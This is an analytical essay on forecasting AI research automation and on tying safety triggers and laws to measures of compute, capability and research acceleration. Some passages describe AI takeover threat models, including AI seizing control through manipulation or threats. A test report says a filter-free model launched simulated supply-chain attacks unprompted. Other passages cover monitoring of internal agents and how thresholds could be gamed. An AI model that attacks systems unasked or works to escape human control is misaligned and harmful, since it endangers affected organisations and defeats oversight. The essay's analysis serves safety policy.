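Forecasters have also defined milestones between today's systems and superintelligence. One, used in the scenario *AI 2027*, is the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it by how many agents an AI company could run and how fast they would work. Using 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

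For a company with 100 research engineers, that means 3,000 agents doing as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. If coding made up 30 percent of the research work, this workforce could speed up the research by a factor of at most 1.43. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a larger effect because they thought the first superhuman coder would also be at least as good as a typical researcher at judging which ideas are worth trying.

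The 30-fold figures measure cost and speed as well as skill. Lifland's median estimate was that AI progressing at its 2024 pace would need about seven months to get from human cost and speed to those figures, and Jurkovic's was six. At that pace, a company could have AI that does all its engineers' coding as cheaply and quickly as they do and still be about half a year short of the milestone.

The time horizon a superhuman coder would need is much harder to estimate. Jurkovic and Lifland both estimated it for tasks like METR's at an 80 percent success rate, but Jurkovic's median was a month and a half and Lifland's was ten years, 80 times as long. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

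By 2026 the AI Futures Project was using a simpler milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The disagreement about time horizons remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thought an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, and Lifland thought 125 years. In their model, using Lifland's figure instead of Kokotajlo's delays the milestone by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The delay is this short because the model has the horizon doubling seven times in those 14 months, or once every two months, compared with once every 4.5 months now.

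A reader objected that no company has to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI. Imagining the outcome wouldn't settle a dispute, since a company that lost either one would probably fall behind its competitors and fail. There is also a wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already let them go because they weren't worth their pay. The project conceded these weaknesses but replied that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

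Another reader suggested comparing spending on AI with spending on salaries. This is easy to measure but could give the signal much too early. At list prices, a typical OpenAI researcher already uses agent time worth more than an engineer's salary, although the agents still fail most of the longer tasks when they work without help.

A graded version of the layoff question seems more promising. A company could ask every few months what share of its software engineers it would give up to keep its agents, much as OpenAI asked its research staff about their teams. The company would reach the automated-coder milestone when its answer was 100 percent. The choice would still be hypothetical, but the answers would show how fast the company was approaching the milestone.

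### A self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra proposes a far more demanding milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself.

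Self-sufficiency comes in stages. To keep running, the systems would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They might then multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, produce chips and build power stations. In the long run they would have to replace scarce materials, adapt to a changing environment and make scientific discoveries that people never made.

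This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run a chip factory isn't self-sufficient if people still run all the factories. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to. The milestone makes clear that anyone who expects a much longer delay has an important disagreement with her.

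At the start of 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She also expected a period when nobody could tell whether it existed, because a few people would still be working in an otherwise automated industry. Safeguards can't wait for self-sufficiency, because AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, through manipulation or threats.

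### The last few percent

Graded measures can track progress through all these milestones, but a threshold can still arise in another way. Amdahl's law shows how the overall speed of a project changes as AI automates more of the work people used to do.

| Share of the old work automated | Total speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Total speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
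| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating 90 percent of the work makes a project about 9 times as fast. Automating 99 percent makes it about 50 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 100 times as fast. The jump is much smaller if AI is only 10 times as fast as people, because going from 90 to 99 percent doesn't even double the project's speed. So near-complete automation has an abrupt effect only if machines are much faster than the people they replace.

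How sudden this feels also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. If the automated share rises by three percentage points a year from 90 percent, total speed goes from 9 to 13, 20 and then 50, so it increases more in the third year than in the first two combined. If the remaining work instead halves each year, total speed goes from 9 to 17, 29 and then 45, and no single year stands out.

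The share of work that people still do is therefore a better warning sign than the share that AI does. A fall from 10 percent to 5 is clearly a halving, while the same change described as a rise from 90 percent to 95 can make it seem that little is left to happen. But as with code shares, small errors matter most when AI's share is close to 100 percent. If a company believes that AI does 98 percent of its research and the figure could be wrong by one point either way, its research could potentially run anywhere from 25 to 50 times as fast as before. Current estimates of how much research AI leads are much less accurate than that.

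### When progress feeds itself

Research can be fast without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without growing outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. The paper's model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an AI system of the same ability. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months.

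Progress can sustain itself only if each proportional gain leads to another at least as large. Suppose efficiency has just doubled in 12 months. If that makes researchers find improvements exactly twice as quickly, the next doubling also takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If they speed up by less, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if they speed up by more, each takes less time.

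Economists express this as an elasticity *E*, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months when *E* is 0.8, and 10.4 and 9.1 months when *E* is 1.2. If *E* stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. This is an "intelligence explosion" in the strict mathematical sense, but in practice some limit would have to bring *E* down first.

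In the basic version of the model, *E* has two parts:

*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. The second part is the loop through AI, in which a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI *c* percent more capable, and each 1 percent of added capability speeds up the search by *b* percent.

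If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, then *E* is 0.9 and progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.7, *E* is 1.02 and progress sustains itself. This is a real threshold because the long-run outcome is very different on either side of it. But crossing it changes little at first, since with *E* at 1.02 each doubling takes only 1.4 percent less time than the last.

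Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. For it to do so, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

The 9 percent may be too high because it relies on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. At 15 points a year, close to the recent pace, a 9 percent gain per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after one year. If productivity only doubled over those 15 points, the gain would be less than 5 percent per point, a third of what the condition requires. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled doesn't show whether the condition is met, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing and the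 condition is about what would happen if it didn't.

Researchers could meet the condition and later stop meeting it if a shortage of data, computing power for experiments or human judgment weakened the link from better AI to better algorithms. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better software can make AI far more capable on existing chips. This progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories, so it could outpace society's ability to adapt.

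### Whether intelligence is all-or-nothing

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improves its own thinking should either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his other main argument, which draws on evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA but differ enormously in ability. He thought this suggested that a machine might become far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

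The argument about diminishing returns holds for a system left to itself, since growth in the model above is exponential only when *E* equals 1. But technologies have grown steadily for decades with *E* well below 1, because companies kept adding researchers and money. The evolutionary argument is also incomplete, because the sudden appearance of human abilities may reflect a change in what evolution selected for rather than a threshold in intelligence. Evolution selected directly for intelligence for only a short time.

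Some technologies have developed gradually and others suddenly. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways and improved over centuries. Powered flight arrived quickly because few people were working on it and there are few intermediate steps between gliding and flying. A nuclear chain reaction requires several breakthroughs at once, and a bomb missing one of them is mostly useless. AI attracts too much money and effort to resemble early flight, so the question is whether general intelligence, like a chain reaction, requires several breakthroughs at once.

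I think the evidence from AI companies now counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's view. AI already helps to improve AI while people still supply most of the central ideas, so self-improvement didn't have to wait until AI had every ability it would need to do the work alone. That doesn't rule out a very fast change later. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, agrees that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level, but he expects the world to have changed a great deal before then.

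Google DeepMind's safety researchers assume that general ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They accept that threshold effects exist. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, improves its answers only once the model is large enough, though the advantage begins small and grows. They found very few tasks on which models went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step, and their two examples, from GPT-3 and GPT-4, each came with a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

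Their argument leaves two ways for effects to be abrupt. One arises because the argument concerns progress relative to inputs, and automated researchers would themselves be an input. If their number grew a hundredfold in a year, AI ability could jump within that year while still rising smoothly relative to research effort. People who have to prepare for the effects need to know how fast ability rises in calendar time.

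A smooth rise in skill can also produce a sudden rise in success at a long task, such as a 32-step attack in which each step has the same chance of success and the first failure ends the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

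As reliability on each step rises from 90 to 98 percent, the chance of a complete attack rises from 3 to 52 percent. Someone who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no threat and then a serious one, whereas tracking the average number of steps completed would give earlier warning. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ, but the same pattern can appear wherever a harmful act needs a long series of successes. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that what matters in practice is often whether the whole task succeeds, which can be hard to predict from a smoother measure.

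### Where the experts part

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report describes four:

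- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way as progress accelerates.
- In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the research, but the discoveries become too small to keep progress going and ability levels off.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI never learns to do some essential tasks, such as devising new research programmes, and people's speed at those tasks limits the whole.
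- In an expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research becomes very fast.

In the evidence from autumn 2026, progress is faster and people are still central to research, which is consistent with the early part of all four scenarios. The explosion and the fizzle differ in whether *E* stays above 1. Under Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, automation never reaches 100 percent, in the first case because some old tasks are hard to automate and in the second because new tasks keep appearing.

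Toner and colleagues doubt that more evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once these were fixed. If AI automates more research tasks every month, a sceptic can reply that those tasks were easy to specify and check.

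The most informative results may also come late. The workshop report arranges research work in four ascending rungs: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. It cites no known benchmarks for the top two, and AI may make little measurable progress on them until shortly before it can do everything. The report suggests timing how long AI takes to climb each of the lower rungs. That would help if the rungs are about equally hard, but mislead if strategy is a different kind of problem.

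Even complete automation of AI research might not affect the rest of the world immediately. An AI that is excellent at improving training methods may need a lot of new data before it can run a factory, and in fields such as medicine even the best experts must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. If these obstacles are large, governments would have some time between the change inside AI companies and its effects outside. If AI can learn new fields from little data and do much of its experimenting in simulation, the rest of the world may not notice the change until its effects are very large.

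## Tying safeguards and laws to graded measures

If AI research can speed up well before the rest of the world notices, companies and governments need to decide in advance what they will do at each level of AI power. A town on a river, facing a simpler version of this problem, might plan to evacuate its lowest streets when the water at a certain bridge reaches four metres. For the plan to work, the town needs a gauge, someone to read it, an allowance for its errors, an agreed action and a rule for when people can go home.

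A trigger for AI needs the same parts: a measure, a level of that measure, and a stated duty, safeguard or decision that takes effect at that level. The measure can be what goes into a model, what the model can do, or what effect it is having. Companies and legislators have adopted triggers of all three kinds.

| Trigger | Measure | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training | The developer, though the European Commission can overrule it | Risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports |
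| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Reports on new models and incidents; for large developers, a public safety framework |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | Ability to attack well-defended systems without human help | OpenAI | Safeguards during development as well as at release |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Filters, access controls, security |
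| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, or AI that could replace the research staff | Anthropic | Stronger security, monitoring of AI development, risk reports with outside review |

### Training compute and revenue

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, and it can change the threshold. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which uses similar tests of compute and revenue, takes effect in January 2027.

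A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross such a line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. If the same model trains on 20 trillion fragments, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

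The best argument for input thresholds is that a developer knows its duties before it has built anything dangerous. An inspector can also check the amount of computing the developer claims to have used against its chips and electricity bills. Nobody has to agree on what intelligence is or wait for a test of the finished model. Small developers can tell, without hiring a lawyer, that the law doesn't apply to them.

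But compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, the pace Cunningham and colleagues estimated, the same ability will take a tenth of the compute after about 30 months. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need 10²⁵, far below California's threshold and right at the European one. Cheaper chips also let more developers of ordinary models cross both thresholds.

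Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. A revenue threshold spares companies compliance costs they can't afford, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model that is as good at breaking into networks as a large company's. Compute and revenue work well for choosing which developers to question, but deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be requires evidence about what the model can do.

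### Levels of capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, so that a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

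Anthropic measures CB-2 against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were compared with its predecessor instead, each might add too little to reach CB-2, even if the models together made the weapon easy to build. The wording still leaves room for judgment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Both can be true, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its missing specialist.

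The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical opens routes that didn't exist before, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026, as a precaution. On August 7, it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra and, according to Reuters, paused internal Astra work that didn't meet the company's strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the level in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to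 a small group of testers.

"Cannot rule out" is a useful rule because it requires the company to act before it has proof. OpenAI's stricter controls already applied during the 25 days between its "cannot rule out" statement and the confirmation. Restricting the dangerous functions also let most customers use the rest of the model, which a simple ban on releasing Critical models would have prevented.

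The restrictions depend on filters, though. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with the cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs without being asked. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without OpenAI's filters, so limiting what customers can do is not enough for a model at this level.

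### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic also has a trigger based on the pace of AI research. The company considers it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers it met if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines by two conditions:

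- "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D"
- it is "plausible" that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration

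"Extended" means over at least three generations of models, which rules out a comparison with one unusually good release. Doubling means making two years' progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, together they produced a ninefold annual gain, and doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one.

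Anthropic stresses that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. If that rate has to rise two- or threefold, researchers need to do four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she thinks the productivity uplift now needed is around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. A law triggered when AI doubled researchers' output would take effect much earlier, when, by the same assumptions, algorithms were improving 1.4 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.2 times as fast.

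Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the unredacted report. The public version put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate and attributed most of the increase to AI. She concluded from it that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has been more cautious. In its August risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By early November, according to Cotra, it was telling prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own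 analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. It is not clear whether that analysis had appeared by the end of November.

I think Cotra has the better reading of the text, though not by much. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, so an estimate of 1.9 that is still rising may be enough, and it only has to be "plausible" that automation is responsible. But the comparison with the fastest earlier progress makes the test harder to meet, and the estimate is sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to METR's analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks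 than its competitors' are.

OpenAI's threshold for the same kind of effect is much higher. In its 2025 framework, one sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Even the top of METR's interval is well below this fivefold speedup. The High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer looks like a direct test of the High level.

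### An estimate of 1.9 and a trigger at 2

Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that progress has doubled. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and whether that sets off a trigger at 2 depends on which figure in the range we compare with 2. It could also depend on whether we count the whole acceleration or only the four fifths that METR credits to AI. Counting only AI's share gives a central figure of about 1.7.

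| Figure compared with 2 | Whole acceleration | AI's four fifths only |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2.8, fires | 2.4, fires |
| Central estimate | 1.9, doesn't fire | 1.7, doesn't fire |
| Lower bound | 1.5, doesn't fire | 1.4, doesn't fire |

Under Anthropic's definition, the whole acceleration counts as long as automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. A stricter rule that counted only AI's part would not be triggered, on the central estimate, until total progress reached 2.25 times the old rate.

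A rule tied to the upper bound triggers early and sometimes unnecessarily. A false alarm causes delay and expense, and the company may lose its competitive position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. False alarms can also lead people to ignore later alarms.

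A rule based on the lower bound has the opposite problem. If the true factor is 2 and the company takes three months to be sure, it makes as much progress as it would have made in six months at the old rate, while still using the safeguards for a lower level. Someone may also steal the model during that time, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

If *p* is the chance that progress has really doubled, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, acting is worthwhile when

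*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If we treat METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, *p* is between 35 and 55 percent, depending on the shape we assume. At 45 percent, the company should act if a miss would be at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Even at 35 percent, it should act if a miss would be about twice as bad.

*F* depends on what the trigger makes the company do. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write risk reports for an outside expert to review. It has good reason to do most of this soon anyway, so a false alarm would mean little more than doing it early, and an upper-bound rule is suitable. A false alarm that stops a training run does far more harm, so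 a rule based on the central estimate is easier to defend there.

The rule for ending a duty should differ from the rule for starting it. If a duty began whenever the estimate rose above 2 and ended whenever it fell below, an estimate that varied between 1.9 and 2.1 would switch the duty on and off every few months. The company could instead keep the duty until the whole interval had stayed below 2 for two assessments in a row. Security for the models should last longer, because the models already produced remain just as capable and worth stealing even if research slows down again.

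### When the measure becomes a target

A company that faces a burdensome duty at a certain level has a reason to stay just below it. It could train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or have agents do 90 percent of a task and give a person the last step so that the task doesn't count as AI-led. It could also choose benchmarks on which progress looks slow. Anthropic compiles the index that METR used to measure its acceleration, and a different set of tests could move the result across the threshold even if everyone reported honestly.

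Companies can also have an incentive to report high measurements. A company that is about to sell shares may want investors to believe that its research is going twice as fast as before. The statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold is a warning about risk, but it also gives investors a reason to buy the shares.

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators rather than relying on one. Suppose a company uses three measures, such as benchmark progress, the share of research that AI leads, and a trial with and without AI. Each detects a real doubling 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

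| The trigger fires when | Doublings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One particular measure fires | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three fires | 99% | 27% |
| At least two fire | 90% | 3% |
| All three fire | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three is better than a single measure on both counts, and it is harder to game because the company would have to manipulate two measures. These figures hold only if the measures make mistakes independently. If all three rely on well-defined tasks that a program can score, they can all be wrong at the same time, so at least one should come from a different kind of work.

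Keeping test questions secret helps too. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, and they want organisations outside the AI companies to maintain private tests and keep writing new ones.

A company can also change the trigger. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for weakening a security requirement just before it was due to apply. He thought this suggested that the company hadn't been meeting the old requirement, though outsiders couldn't check, and he added that other companies had made worse security commitments. A simple remedy would be to let a company tighten a trigger at once but loosen it only after a fixed delay, say six months.

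### Outside evaluators and redacted evidence

At Anthropic, the people who measure progress work for the company that would bear the burden if their measurements triggered new safeguards. McCandlish is also its responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. He may judge the evidence fairly, but the measurements should be made by someone without a stake in the result.

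METR's reviews show that an outsider with enough data can add an independent estimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the February risk report that METR criticised relied substantially on evidence readers couldn't see, including internal research tests. By November, METR had seen far more data and could make its own estimate.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. One outside group has checked Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic redacted so much that nobody has been able to check METR's.

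McCandlish's fear of helping other companies go faster is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government agency or a second group of evaluators who would see it in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. A standing legal duty to give an agency the full report would be better than a single subpoena, because it would cover every large developer and wouldn't depend on one company's willingness to let evaluators in.

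### Measuring fast enough

The public learned only on November 5 that Anthropic's models from mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If progress was twice as fast as before, those three and a half months brought as much progress as seven months once did. Brinsa points out that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. At the doubled pace, an annual assessment could be out of date by what used to be two years of progress. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

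People who follow AI closely can also be surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5, and six weeks later METR's figure was 1.9. Some of that rise comes from better data rather than faster research, but a planner who waited for a settled number would still have been late.

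An early-warning margin allows for this delay. Suppose a government adopts RAND's suggested level of 50 percent of AI research as its trigger, applies it to the share of work Claude leads at Anthropic, and checks every six months. The earlier extrapolations from August's 26 percent put the next reading at 51 or 92 percent. At 92 percent, the share would have risen from well below the trigger to nearly complete automation between two readings. To be sure of acting before 50 percent, the government would have to start at about 25 percent or measure much more often.

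Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, developers could have to measure monthly and get an outside review at an estimate of 1.5, and adopt the full set of protections at 2. California already requires large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could require those summaries to include the pace of research without creating a new reporting system.

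### Levels with no binding consequence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and said the changes in version 3.0 would strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause, and would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

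Crossing a threshold now obliges Anthropic to do less than before. Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the second list on its own. It does promise to follow that list when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Some of its security and safety goals are public targets against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments".

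Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the newest models. This problem is real, but the old pledge was supposed to hold under this kind of pressure. Rivals can also see from the new policy that staying close behind Anthropic makes it less likely to pause.

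A binding rule for all developers would remove that difficulty. Freedom Bunker reports that on November 30 Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

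A waiting period requires only a decision about whether a new model advances the frontier, not an estimate of acceleration, and it ends automatically. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express reported that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that pace, a 14-day wait leaves four weeks in which the newest model can help before its successor is ready. With a 60-day wait, the successor would be finished more than two weeks before the older model could start work. With a 90-day wait, two newer models would already exist.

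Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about who would control the officials with power over it. He also thought that only large companies could afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would end up writing the rules and keeping others out. Giving a law an automatic end date and a narrow duty partly addresses the first objection. Covering only companies above a set level of revenue or compute partly addresses the second, which is another reason to keep simple input thresholds for deciding whom a law covers.

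Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the delay. So a company can slow down without any trigger, but outsiders couldn't have predicted it and competitors don't have to do the same. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

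### What companies should publish

Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what AI companies and the public know about how AI is built. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the figures the company began publishing in September and plans to keep publishing. They include the share of research that Claude leads, the number of agents at work on the company's main internal platform (about 30,000 at any time), and data on how it monitors them. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August. The monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work.

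These figures are useful for spotting changes but hard to use as triggers. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Anthropic warns that safety research may need a lot of thought and little computing power. A company could therefore raise the 6 percent by running larger experiments without making anything safer. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics, verify its safety practices and report incidents, which would make the figures easier to trust.

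According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time, asked other companies to do the same and suggested using this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is continuous, takes almost no effort to collect and has no human-level ceiling.

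Perplexity depends on the text, however, so companies would need a common set of documents that none of their models had trained on. It also doesn't measure what models gain in later training, when they learn to carry out long tasks. A company could report slow progress in perplexity while its agents were quickly getting better at research.

Sarma and colleagues would like the companies to track research automation in a standard format so that they can share the results if they need to coordinate. A trigger based on acceleration would require, at a minimum, each new model's score on a fixed, independently chosen set of tests and the date when most of the company's researchers could start using the model. Brinsa reports that METR found this date especially useful for unreleased models. Anyone with the scores and dates could calculate how fast a company's models were improving and whether the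 rate had doubled. Competitors would learn how fast the company was moving, but very little about how to catch up.
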